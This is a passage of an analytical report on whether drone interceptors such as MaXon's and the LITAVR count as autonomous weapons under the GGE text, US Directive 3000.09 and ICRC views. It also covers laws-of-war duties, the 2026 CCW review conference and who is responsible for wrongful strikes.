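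A broader system may also include more people. If an officer in the situation centre assigns a particular Shahed to a crew, that officer might count as a person operating the system. An interceptor that looks autonomous on its launch pad could then fall outside paragraph 25 because someone tens of kilometres away picked its target. Excluding it would make sense if the officer chose one object, but not if the officer only told the crew to defend a zone.

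### The American categories

Directive 3000.09 divides self-guiding weapons into more categories than the other two definitions do. A **semi-autonomous** weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software can find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, set the exact time to fire and home in on the selected target, as long as the operator decides which target to attack.

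This category includes "fire-and-forget" missiles that lock on after launch, but only if crews use them in a way that makes it as likely as possible that the missile's sensor, when it switches on, can find only the targets the operator selected. The classification thus depends partly on how crews use the weapon and what else is flying nearby.

An **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but it is designed so that a person (a "human on the loop") can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Under the directive, such a weapon is still autonomous, so a cancel button doesn't make an interceptor semi-autonomous.

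Paragraph 25 probably leads to the same result, though less clearly. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), required in its definition that no operator intervene "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. A supervisor who watches without acting plainly does not take part in those tasks. The adopted sentence lacks that phrase, but a system that can attack while its supervisor does nothing can still attack without intervention.

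Under the directive, senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is fielded. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they are for the local defence of occupied bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that are time-critical or involve more weapons than the defenders could otherwise handle. The second exemption covers only weapons that select equipment, rather than people, as targets. It suits the Phalanx, which has seconds to stop an incoming missile.

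An interceptor that protects an air base from a drone raid could also qualify for the exemption, because its target is equipment and a large raid is the kind of attack the exemption describes. The exemption would be harder to justify for an interceptor that hunts 30 km away, which is hardly local defence, or for one that guards an electrical substation with nobody inside. The interceptor's supervisor must also be able to stop it. If it approached a jet-powered drone head-on from 500 metres, the supervisor would have about one second left to recognise the target and decide, so a cancel button alone would not be convincing evidence of supervision.

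Even exempt weapons must meet the directive's other requirements, including allowing commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive binds only the American armed forces, so it would apply to their Bumblebee V2 but not to a Ukrainian crew with a MaXon interceptor. As Janes described it, the Bumblebee V2 is semi-autonomous because the operator obtains the lock.

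The directive and paragraph 25 also treat extra capabilities differently. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to attack only what an operator selected, whereas the GGE's paragraph classifies a system by what it is "capable" of. This matters for drones because a software update can add or unlock a search mode without visibly changing the aircraft.

### Who does the selecting?

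All three definitions depend on the word "select", but Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. In military practice, selection takes several steps. Planners start with many possible targets and narrow them down by one criterion after another, until someone approves an attack on those that remain.

Before an interceptor hits a Shahed, engineers write the target profile, an officer and an operator pick the radar track, and software searches the camera picture. Each step rules out some of the things the interceptor might otherwise hit.

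Sari describes two readings of "select", one of which includes both the human choice of a category and the machine's search for an example of it. Selection in this sense is never fully automatic, because even the most independent weapon uses criteria that people gave it. A definition that required selection without any human intervention would therefore cover no weapons if taken strictly.

Alternatively, selection can mean only the machine's part, which is finding a particular object that fits the target description. Selection is then fully automatic, but only because the definition ignores what people did beforehand. This definition is also too broad, because even a simple missile seeker has to separate its target from the background and would therefore count as selecting it.

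Sari concludes that definitions should focus on how the operator and the system divide the work. This is a better approach than arguing about whether a drone "selects", because testers can check how many objects the interceptor might still attack after the last human decision. If only one remains, a person has selected the target, but if twenty remain, the software makes the final choice, even if people ruled out thousands of others.

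Sari expects autonomous weapons to perform only some of the late steps of target selection for the foreseeable future, such as matching an object to a profile, because a weapon carries far less computing power and information than a headquarters. That is true of small interceptors. But one of the late steps determines which aircraft gets hit, so the software's part in the selection is important even though it is small.

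### Four ways to choose a target

A pilot who locks on to one drone, as on the LITAVR with terminal guidance, has determined a specific target, so paragraph 25 does not cover the attack. Under the American directive, the interceptor is semi-autonomous. It also falls outside the ICRC's description, because the pilot knows the target and roughly when and where the interceptor will hit it.

An interceptor whose lock drifts to another object is only slightly harder to classify, because the pilot still chose one target and the software attacked another by mistake, much as a guided missile may go astray. But if the designers programmed the software to accept any similar object whenever it loses the first, the switch is no longer a malfunction, and the interceptor can attack something that nobody chose.

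**With MaXon's interceptor, a person picks a radar track and the drone finds the target.** The operator has not seen the target, but the track refers to one particular object, the one producing the radar echo. Norway's convoy is similarly specific because its place and time distinguish it from every other convoy. The better reading is therefore that the operator has determined a specific target, at least when they pick the track shortly before the drone's camera takes over.

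The case becomes weaker if several aircraft are close together. A camera with a 60-degree view covers an area about 580 metres wide at a distance of 500 metres, so two or three drones flying side by side 200 metres apart fit in the picture. The operator chose one, but the software may be unable to tell which. It will follow whichever it detects first or scores highest, unless it also uses the radar position to choose between them.

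Under the directive, the crew would have to make it likely that only the selected drone was in view, for example by attacking Shaheds separated from their group. So the same interceptor could be semi-autonomous against a single Shahed but hard to classify against a tight formation. The ICRC's description is no easier to apply, because the operator chooses a track and can follow it on the display but may not know whether it is a Shahed, a decoy or a friendly drone.

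**The drone attacks anything that matches a profile in an area.** Such a drone is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions, provided it is lethal enough for paragraph 25. According to the chair, a system still counts if it determines its own targets within a category. Tight limits on area and time make the weapon safer and may make it easier to use lawfully, but they do not identify a specific target.

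A commander might try to avoid this result by calling tonight's raid a "specific group". The argument is reasonable if radar has already shown a formation and the order is to attack its members. It fails if the order comes before any drones have appeared, because there is no formation to identify yet. Norway's requirement that a group's members share a place and time would also exclude a raid that arrives from several directions over six hours.

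Yartura claims that its Dancer interceptor keeps attacking until it hits. Repeated attacks on the same drone would not make the Dancer an autonomous weapon, because the crew already chose that target. If the software switches to a different drone after a miss, no person has chosen the new target, unless both drones belong to a formation that the crew chose.

In practice, the software may be unable to distinguish between attacking its original target again and attacking a new one. After a head-on miss, an interceptor flying at 97 m/s and accelerating sideways at three times gravity needs about ten seconds to turn round. In that time, an ordinary Shahed flies about 500 metres, out of the camera's view. If the software then attacks the first Shahed-shaped object it finds, it behaves the same way whether that object is the original target or another one. If the test is capability, such an interceptor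 should count as autonomous even if most of its second attacks are on the original target.

Requiring a new approval after a miss would avoid that label, because a person would again have chosen the target.

| How the target is chosen | GGE, paragraph 25 | US Directive 3000.09 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person locks on to one drone | Not covered | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| A person picks a radar track and the drone finds it | Probably not covered if the track still leads to one object | Semi-autonomous if the selected drone is likely to be the only one in view | Unclear |
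| The drone attacks anything that matches a profile in an area | Covered | Autonomous, even with a supervisor | Autonomous |
| The drone may pick a different target after a miss | Covered, unless people chose the whole group | Autonomous, unless an operator selected the whole group | Autonomous |

Russia's Yolka is hard to classify because accounts differ on whether it locks on before or after launch. If it locks on before launch, a person has locked it on to one drone. If it locks on afterwards, it is close to the American description of a fire-and-forget weapon, as long as the soldier fired it at a particular drone. A soldier who fired it towards a noise, hoping the camera would find something, would not have chosen a specific target.

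### Is a drone that only rams drones lethal?

A Shahed has no one on board to be killed when an interceptor destroys it. This raises a problem only under paragraph 25, since neither the American definition nor the ICRC's requires a weapon to be lethal.

The GGE had argued for years about the word "lethal." *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, quotes a draft that defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person. Under that draft, a weapon with this capacity would still count as lethal if it was used only to injure people or damage objects. Critics replied that lethality is an effect of using a weapon rather than a characteristic of the weapon.

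In the final week, Israel, Japan, Greece and South Korea supported adding the words "with lethal force". Belgium feared that this would leave out cyber weapons and weapons designed to be less than lethal, and Denmark noted that the laws of war do not use lethality as a criterion for weapons. Switzerland proposed "with force" as a compromise. The sentence the group adopted requires the engagement to result in loss of life, but the words "capable of" precede that requirement, and the chair said that they apply to the manner of engagement as well.

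An interceptor can therefore be lethal if it could kill someone, even if it never has. One with explosives clearly could, since it could kill the crew of a helicopter. The Yolka carries no explosives, but it could certainly kill a person it struck, because a one-kilogram drone flying at the Yolka's top speed of 200 km/h has about as much energy as a 16-kilogram weight dropped from ten metres.

Recognition software makes mistakes, as the Delft flights showed, so an interceptor could attack a helicopter or a person even if its manufacturer objects that it recognises only Shaheds. If the software were perfectly reliable, the interceptor might be incapable of a lethal engagement, apart from falling wreckage. A better objection to calling it lethal is that if possible mistakes count, almost every physical weapon is lethal and the word excludes very little. Several delegations would have welcomed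 that, since they did not want lethality in the definition.

Debris from a successful interception strengthens the case for calling interceptors lethal, because it can kill someone on the ground and the adopted sentence does not require the person who dies to be the target. But it would be odd to call a weapon lethal solely because of debris from its target, since a net that brought down the same Shahed could also kill someone that way. An interceptor that caught small drones in a net and lowered them by parachute would have the best claim to be non-lethal.

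The American directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some forms of jamming do. Ramming is kinetic, so an interceptor that rams its target does not qualify for this exemption, even if it poses little danger to people.

### Is it just a small, slow missile?

Heat-seeking missiles have steered themselves into aircraft since the 1950s, and few people call them autonomous weapons. A soldier with a shoulder-fired missile points it at an aircraft, waits for a signal that the seeker has locked on, and fires. After that, usually no one can call the missile back. Some argue that an interceptor drone is not an autonomous weapon either if a person picks the target, waits for its camera to lock on, and launches it in the same way.

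The argument is strong for interceptors that lock on to a target their pilot has seen. The pilot makes the same decision as the soldier, and the drone may use the same steering rule, proportional navigation. A pilot with a working radio link may also be able to turn the drone away, whereas the soldier can do nothing after firing, so it would be strange to treat the drone as the more autonomous weapon.

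Governments have also tried to keep such missiles out of the definition. The American directive expressly classes fire-and-forget weapons as semi-autonomous if they meet the condition described above. In Geneva on 31 August, Germany said some delegations worried that excluding fire-and-forget systems could make the definition too narrow, because an exclusion meant for familiar missiles would also cover newer, more autonomous weapons.

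An interceptor drone might have more freedom than a missile partly because it flies for longer. A shoulder-fired missile reaches a target a few kilometres away in roughly ten seconds, while the newest P1-SUN interceptor can fly for 15 minutes. During that time its target can turn, other aircraft can arrive and the crew's information about the airspace can become outdated. A drone can also circle, wait and attack again, whereas most missiles get only one pass.

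Interceptors also differ from simple heat-seekers in their sensors. A simple heat-seeker follows a source of heat without recognising what it is, so a flare can divert it. An interceptor's software compares sensor data with a profile of a Shahed, which should make it better at ignoring the wrong objects and can make an attack on one marked drone safer. But the ability to recognise objects can also make a fully autonomous version of the same drone practical, because operators could send it into an area without choosing a target.

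Older weapons can also count as autonomous. The Phalanx, which Sari notes entered service in 1980, fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode. Heat-seeking missiles do not count because a soldier or pilot normally chooses the target, and the same reasoning excludes an interceptor only when its crew chooses the target.

Missiles that lock on after launch are the closest comparison to MaXon's interceptor, and they are less reassuring than shoulder-fired ones. One of them, a Patriot, killed an American F/A-18 pilot in 2003. People had reacted to a particular track on a screen, but nobody had chosen the aircraft that the missile's seeker found.

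## What do the laws of war ask of the person who launches one?

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to an interceptor whether or not it counts as autonomous. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States, Israel and Turkey are not. Many of its rules still bind those three as customary law, the practices that states follow because they regard them as legally required.

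Shooting down a drone to protect a city is an "attack" under the Protocol, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The article also extends the rules to any air warfare that may affect civilians on land, including an interception above a town, where wreckage could fall on people. Over open sea, the Protocol requires only "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians.

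### What the rules require

A crew may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it brings a definite military advantage at the time. A Shahed qualifies by nature because it is a weapon. A shop-bought quadcopter qualifies by use while enemy soldiers scout with it, but a journalist or a rescue team may fly the same model.

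Article 57 also requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances, so an operator with two seconds before impact is required to check less than one with a minute. But the article also covers the choice of method, so a commander can't use the lack of time to excuse every missed check. If the crew could have chased the drone instead of meeting it head-on, with little risk of losing it, the commander is partly to blame for the lack of time.

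The last rule is proportionality. A crew must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The attack is judged on what they could reasonably have expected beforehand, regardless of how it turned out.

### Over a front line and over a city

Over trenches and empty fields, wreckage seldom threatens civilians, and verification is the harder duty because so many small drones look alike. But these rules hardly cover the mistake that crews there are most likely to make, which is destroying a friendly drone. The rules protect civilians and civilian objects, and a friendly military drone is neither, so an interceptor can comply fully with the law of war and still endanger its own side. A crew that carelessly shot down ten of its neighbours' drones might be breaking orders, but it would not be violating the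 duty to spare civilians.

A large drone arriving over a city at night from enemy territory is usually easier to classify. If the government has closed its airspace to civilian flights, few innocent explanations remain. The main legal problem is the danger that falling wreckage poses to civilians below. The Protocol makes no exception for a defender's own population, so a Ukrainian crew must take account of civilians in Kyiv just as it would those in Russia.

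Proportionality will rarely forbid the interception itself, because destroying an armed drone is a considerable military advantage. It is less clear whether the lives saved in the city also count towards that advantage, since the rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Precautions matter more in practice because they govern where and when the crew attacks.

Suppose an interceptor is chasing a Shahed above a housing estate. Falling wreckage would kill 0.05 people on average if the interceptor struck now, and 0.001 if it waited until the Shahed was over open country. Waiting also adds a 10% chance that the Shahed escapes, and a Shahed that escapes kills two people on average. The expected toll is then 0.05 deaths for striking now and about 0.2 for waiting, so the crew should strike. If waiting added only a 1% chance of escape, the expected toll of waiting would be about 0.02,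 and the crew should wait. No operator can do this calculation during a chase, and the law does not require such figures, but a headquarters could do it in advance and mark on the map where crews should hold back.

### The duty to verify

Sari examines the first of the precautions, target verification, in detail. It appears in Article 57(2)(a)(i), and he regards it as customary law too. He divides it into four elements:

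- **Information gathering** is collecting the facts about a possible target.
- **Reliability assessment** is judging how far to trust those facts.
- **Legal characterisation** is deciding whether an object with those features is a military objective.
- **Individuation** is establishing which particular person or object the attack will strike.

When an operator sends a weapon against a specific target they have already chosen, they must verify that target before launch. Sari considers the case where the operator gives the system a category of target and the system finds an example. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, which nobody has identified at launch. The operator can determine beforehand whether enemy attack drones are lawful targets, but not whether the object the camera detects eight minutes later will be one. So the operator cannot fully discharge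 the duty by the time they activate the system, and the duty continues until someone or something has identified the object.

The ICRC takes the opposite view. In Sari's account, it suggests that the user must complete verification before launch and holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. This position is attractive because Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and software does neither in the legal sense, so if part of the duty remains after the last human decision, there may be nobody to perform it.

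But if Sari is right about what the duty attaches to, the ICRC's rule is very demanding. An operator who can't know which object the weapon will strike could launch only when every object it might plausibly strike is a lawful target. Limits on area, time and target type can meet that condition in some places, such as a strip of closed airspace with no friendly or civilian flights. In busier airspace, the operator would have to keep the interceptor on the ground or choose the target themselves.

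Sari points out that proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so the operator has to verify the target first. An operator who has not finished verifying the target at launch can't have finished weighing the civilian harm either. Sari also notes that in 2021 Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute left open how far ahead people may make such assessments and how long they stay valid.

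### One interceptor, one radar track

The operator of a MaXon interceptor selects a radar track and presses Start before the camera has found anything. The track might be 25 km away, moving at a Shahed's speed towards an electrical substation.

| Element | Before the operator presses Start | After the camera finds an object |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Radar gives position, speed and course; the situation centre may know of friendly flights | The camera adds a picture |
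| Reliability assessment | The operator can ask whether a second radar sees the track | Software scores the match; the operator can look if the link works |
| Legal characterisation | An enemy attack drone is a military objective | The earlier judgement holds only if the object really is one |
| Individuation | The track refers to one object, unless others are close by | Software settles which object the interceptor will hit |

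If the Shahed is alone in the sky, the two views lead to nearly the same result. The operator has chosen a specific target, so even on Sari's account the operator must verify it before launch, and the camera only confirms it. The views differ when a second aircraft flies near the track. On Sari's account, the duty to verify has then not yet been met when the camera starts searching, because the operator's choice no longer determines what the interceptor will hit. On the ICRC's view, the operator should not have pressed Start without some way of excluding the second aircraft.

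Suppose operators choose the right kind of object 95% of the time, and after launch the camera software rejects nine in ten wrong objects and accepts every Shahed. Out of 1,000 launches, 50 are at wrong objects. The software rejects 45 of these, which leaves 955 attacks, five of them (about 0.5%) on wrong objects. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so it would be strange if an operator who had such a check could leave it out.

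Suppose the operators trust the software so much that they launch at tracks they are only 60% sure of. In 1,000 launches, the software rejects 360 of the 400 wrong objects, but 40 of the remaining 640 attacks are still wrongful, or about 6%. The best reason for the ICRC's strictness is that a later check tempts people to launch on weaker evidence. The sensible course is to require both checks, so that the operator must be satisfied before launch and the camera check can only cancel the attack, not make up for a lack of justification at launch.

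The Protocol's duty to call off an attack clearly continues after launch, which supports Sari to some extent. But the duty applies only once the mistake "becomes apparent", and no one will notice the mistake if the link has failed or nobody is watching the video. The newest LITAVR avoids most of this difficulty because its operator gives the order to attack after lock-on. If the video reaches the operator, they can complete all four elements themselves.

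### What the GGE agreed on human control

The GGE's final report of September 2026 contains a "set of elements" for a possible future instrument, but is not itself a treaty. The chair summarised the report a week after its adoption for the committee preparing the review conference, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In that summary, the report affirms that IHL applies, with related prohibitions, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. It also lists measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life and addresses responsibility.

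The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft, which banned the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. An interceptor that might attack any similar object within its 30 km range after a miss could be hard to use lawfully under such a rule. The adopted version still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, according to Human Rights Watch.

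Delegates argued longest about human control. In 2025 the chair asked them whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a system selects and engages targets, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. By the final week, even the ICRC said it does not. In a United Nations transcript of that debate, the ICRC's delegate says the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself.

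One proposal in that debate would have gone further and required people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. Singapore objected that nobody could intervene meaningfully in some cases, such as air defence against threats that arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for a ship's gun, or for an interceptor meeting a jet-powered drone head-on from 500 metres. It is much weaker for a chase that lasts a minute, and a rule could treat the two situations differently.

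Israel objected to the order of the words in "human judgement and control" because it might suggest that someone has to control the system continuously. It preferred "control and human judgement", since people can exercise judgement through the system's design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Britain thought this too narrow, because some of the controls that keep a weapon lawful are not human ones. One example is a geographic boundary in an interceptor's software, though a person has to decide where to draw it.

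The drafts also listed practical measures, such as limits on target types, area and duration. Human Rights Watch asked delegates to keep two others: an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the system. The ICRC called the listed measures a minimum, while Canada said they were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make the safeguards optional.

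The disagreement matters less than it seems to because, as the ICRC's delegate acknowledged, the measures set no maximum area or time. A commander could satisfy them with a circle of 5 km or 50 km. A limit on the number of engagements would have been more useful for interceptors. An earlier draft mentioned one, and the ICRC and several states wanted it restored. With a limit of one engagement, a drone that missed its target would need new approval before attacking another.

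The ICRC also wanted to restrict LAWS to objects that are military by nature. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but may have returned to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Under the restriction, interceptors could still hunt Shaheds, but they could not search by themselves for shop-bought quadcopters, which are military only by use. Such quadcopters are common over the front, so this would be a real limit on autonomous interception there. The July draft had already dropped the restriction.

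### What fell out of the text, and what Turkey put on record

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, the day before adoption, and explained the changes. One paragraph had been removed because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" would have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted the removal, noting that the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

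According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also omits earlier references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it now covers only IHL rather than all international law. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria also complained to the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

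Part of the deleted requirements survives, because the chair told the committee that people must still be able to understand a system's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a lower standard than reliability, since a crew can understand that its interceptor sometimes mistakes a bird for a drone and still have an unreliable interceptor. The ICRC had also urged delegates to keep a requirement for testing in realistic and variable conditions, which for an interceptor would mean testing it around trees, glare and friendly drones.

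Turkey used the last afternoon to state its reservations, which appear in another United Nations transcript. It was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that:

- the elements create no new legal obligations, and "must" refers only to duties a state already has;
- references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use;
- paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation";
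- each state conducts legal reviews of weapons according to its own obligations, which for Turkey do not include Additional Protocol I.

The second point is close to what the ICRC had said. Self-protection is more troublesome, because Turkey did not explain what it covers. A drone can protect itself by swerving away from an interceptor or by ramming it, but only ramming uses force against a target. If a person authorised "self-protection" before take-off without specifying which, the software might attack something that nobody had considered.

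### Reviewing the weapon before anyone launches it

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This review happens long before any engagement and is the best time to examine what an operator can't check in flight, such as how often the software attacks the wrong object.

It can be hard to decide what such a review of an interceptor should cover. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that the GGE describes a weapon system so loosely that a state might have to review a radar network along with the drone. That would be burdensome, but it makes some sense for MaXon's interceptor, because the operator verifies the target on the radar display and a review of the drone alone would miss errors that begin there.

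Software updates also make review harder. If a manufacturer changes the target profile every few weeks to keep up with new Shaheds, a full review of each version is impractical, and a review of the first version soon becomes a poor guide to the drones in use. A state could instead review the limits on how the software may change, and repeat the tests on friendly and civilian aircraft after each update.

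### The review conference of November 2026

The 128 states that are parties to the CCW then met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday the 21st. They gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on LAWS. They will not decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is complete, according to JURIST.

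Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported doing it in one year. By Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It then became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the conference's president, Julien Thöni, confirmed in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

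The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, JURIST reports. Russia maintained that existing law governs these weapons. It had told the preparatory committee in September that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. In September Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in favour of negotiations, but the two figures don't show how much support grew, because the later one includes states that were only open to a protocol.

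Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it delays a ban on autonomous weapons against people. The critics have the stronger argument about legal force, because CCW decisions need consensus. The states that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can therefore also refuse to make the finished text binding in 2028. But Thöni is right that, under the same rule, the conference might have agreed on no mandate at all.

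Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty will have to seek it outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many countries that buy interceptors without binding the largest powers that build them. For now, crews that launch interceptors have the same legal duties as they had before the conference.

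### Who answers for a wrongful hit?

Suppose an interceptor chases a radar track over a city and strikes an ambulance helicopter. The state is the first to answer for the strike. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The state can't blame the software, because its own forces chose to use it. But it might not have violated the law if its crew did everything feasible to verify the target. After the *Vincennes* destroyed the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

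Holding a person criminally responsible is harder. Under the Protocol, an attack on civilians is a war crime when the attacker acts wilfully, and an operator who honestly and reasonably took the helicopter for a Shahed did not act wilfully. Some international judges have counted recklessness as wilful, which might cover an operator who ignored a warning that a helicopter was in the area. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but if the operator made a reasonable mistake, there was no crime to prevent. National military law can still punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime.

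The downing of Flight MH17 had a different legal outcome. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder for helping to supply and deploy the Buk missile system. The judges thought it likely that the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft. This was no defence for the three men, because they were not lawful combatants and had no right to shoot down any aircraft. A soldier in a regular air-defence unit may lawfully shoot down enemy military aircraft, so he might face no criminal penalty for the same mistake.

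Many people also share responsibility for an interceptor. Engineers, perhaps in another country, write the target profile, an officer assigns the track, and an operator presses Start. Each may have acted reasonably. In a statement to the GGE in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the draft text's recognition that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but argued that responsibility means little unless people have meaningful control. Panama likewise argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible. Britain warned against concentrating on one person at one moment, saying that governance earlier in a weapon's life also keeps its use lawful.

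Britain's point is persuasive when the error is in the target profile, because no operator could have noticed it in the last three seconds. But it could also give each person involved a reason to blame someone else. A government could reduce that risk by naming, before an interceptor enters service, who approves the profile, who decides where crews may use the interceptor and who confirms each target. The interceptor and its ground station would also have to record the radar track, the camera picture and the time of each command, so that investigators could tell whether an operator made a reasonable mistake or never looked.

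## Does it matter that the target is a machine?

An attack drone has nobody aboard. It can't suffer, surrender or turn out to be a civilian, so the usual moral objections to letting software choose targets are weak when the target is a drone. They apply again when the software hits something else by mistake, or when someone uses the same technology against targets on the ground. A looser standard for attacks on drones is therefore defensible only if it stays limited to drones.

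### The case for letting software decide

Rights groups and the Red Cross object that autonomous weapons leave machines to interpret the law on legitimate targets, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). A Shahed drone leaves little to interpret because it is always a weapon, whereas a soldier on the ground may be trying to surrender and a figure in a field may be a farmer. Another common objection, that autonomous weapons reduce human beings to data points, does not apply to a Shahed because the target is not a person.

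But letting a Shahed through can kill people. On the night of 29–30 July 2026, Russia sent 358 missiles, drones and decoys at Ukraine and killed at least eight people, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 30, 2026* (2026). Several recent raids had been larger, with more than 500. Interceptor drones could not have prevented all of these deaths, because Russia has been putting more missiles into its raids to exploit Ukraine's shortage of weapons that can stop ballistic missiles. Drones still get through, however. The institute's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* describes a raid in which Ukraine stopped 154 of 185 drones, decoys and similar weapons, and 23 drones hit something.

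Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants machines to do the fighting "whenever possible" because that saves soldiers' lives, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. Drone pilots have themselves become prime targets, so an army can reduce its losses by keeping fewer of them near the front. *Tech response* reports that some Shaheds now carry R-60 air-to-air missiles, which also puts the crews of aircraft that hunt them at risk. An interceptor drone can attack these Shaheds without endangering a pilot.

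Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, thinks Ukraine should change its rules against fully autonomous targeting. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. Companies elsewhere are also automating interception. In a test by the American firm Fortem, software planned and coordinated five interceptions with no human involvement, Unmanned Airspace reports. Fortem's chief executive, Jon Gruen, says in Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system* that defending against swarms is "no longer a hypothetical challenge". His company sells such defences, however, and five interceptions are far fewer than a raid of 500 drones would require. The Swedish start-up Nordic Air Defence has gone further in its design. Its half-kilogram interceptor is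 autonomous by default and the data link is optional, according to Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor*.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human approval is worth defending. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Hoskins calls the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the software. Hoskins adds that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever it has. The experiments on automation bias support the claim about deference. But if human approval is worthless, that is also true for attacks on people, so this argument can't justify relaxing the rules only for attacks on drones.

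### How much would dropping approval gain?

Suppose 30 Shaheds cross an area where five crews each have time for two launches. Ukraine's security council puts the interceptors' success rate at about 60%, so ten launches would bring down about six Shaheds. If software did the flying and each crew could launch five interceptors each time, the crews would bring down about 26.

Nearly all of that gain comes from automating the flight. Each pilot would approve five attacks per round, which would take 30 seconds at six seconds each. If all five requests arrived together, the last would wait 24 seconds, which is tolerable in a long chase but not in a head-on approach.

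Ukraine's results also suggest that defenders can do well without giving up human approval. Ukraine shot down just over 80% of Russian drones and missiles in late 2025 and 92% in May 2026, against a goal of 95%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Newly-announced Litavr interceptor is a model microcosm of Ukraine’s drone innovation programs*. The defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, UNITED24 Media reports. Reaching the goal would still matter, because three percentage points of a 500-weapon raid is 15 weapons.

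It is hard to tell how strictly the ministry applies its rule. MaXon's operator orders the attack before the camera has found the target, so the system satisfies the rule only if someone then watches the video and can cancel the attack. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military used "autonomous" for almost anything unmanned.

There is still a case for dropping human approval when an interceptor attacks a jet-powered drone head-on or has lost its link, but only in airspace where no friendly or civilian aircraft are flying.

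### The same drone against other targets

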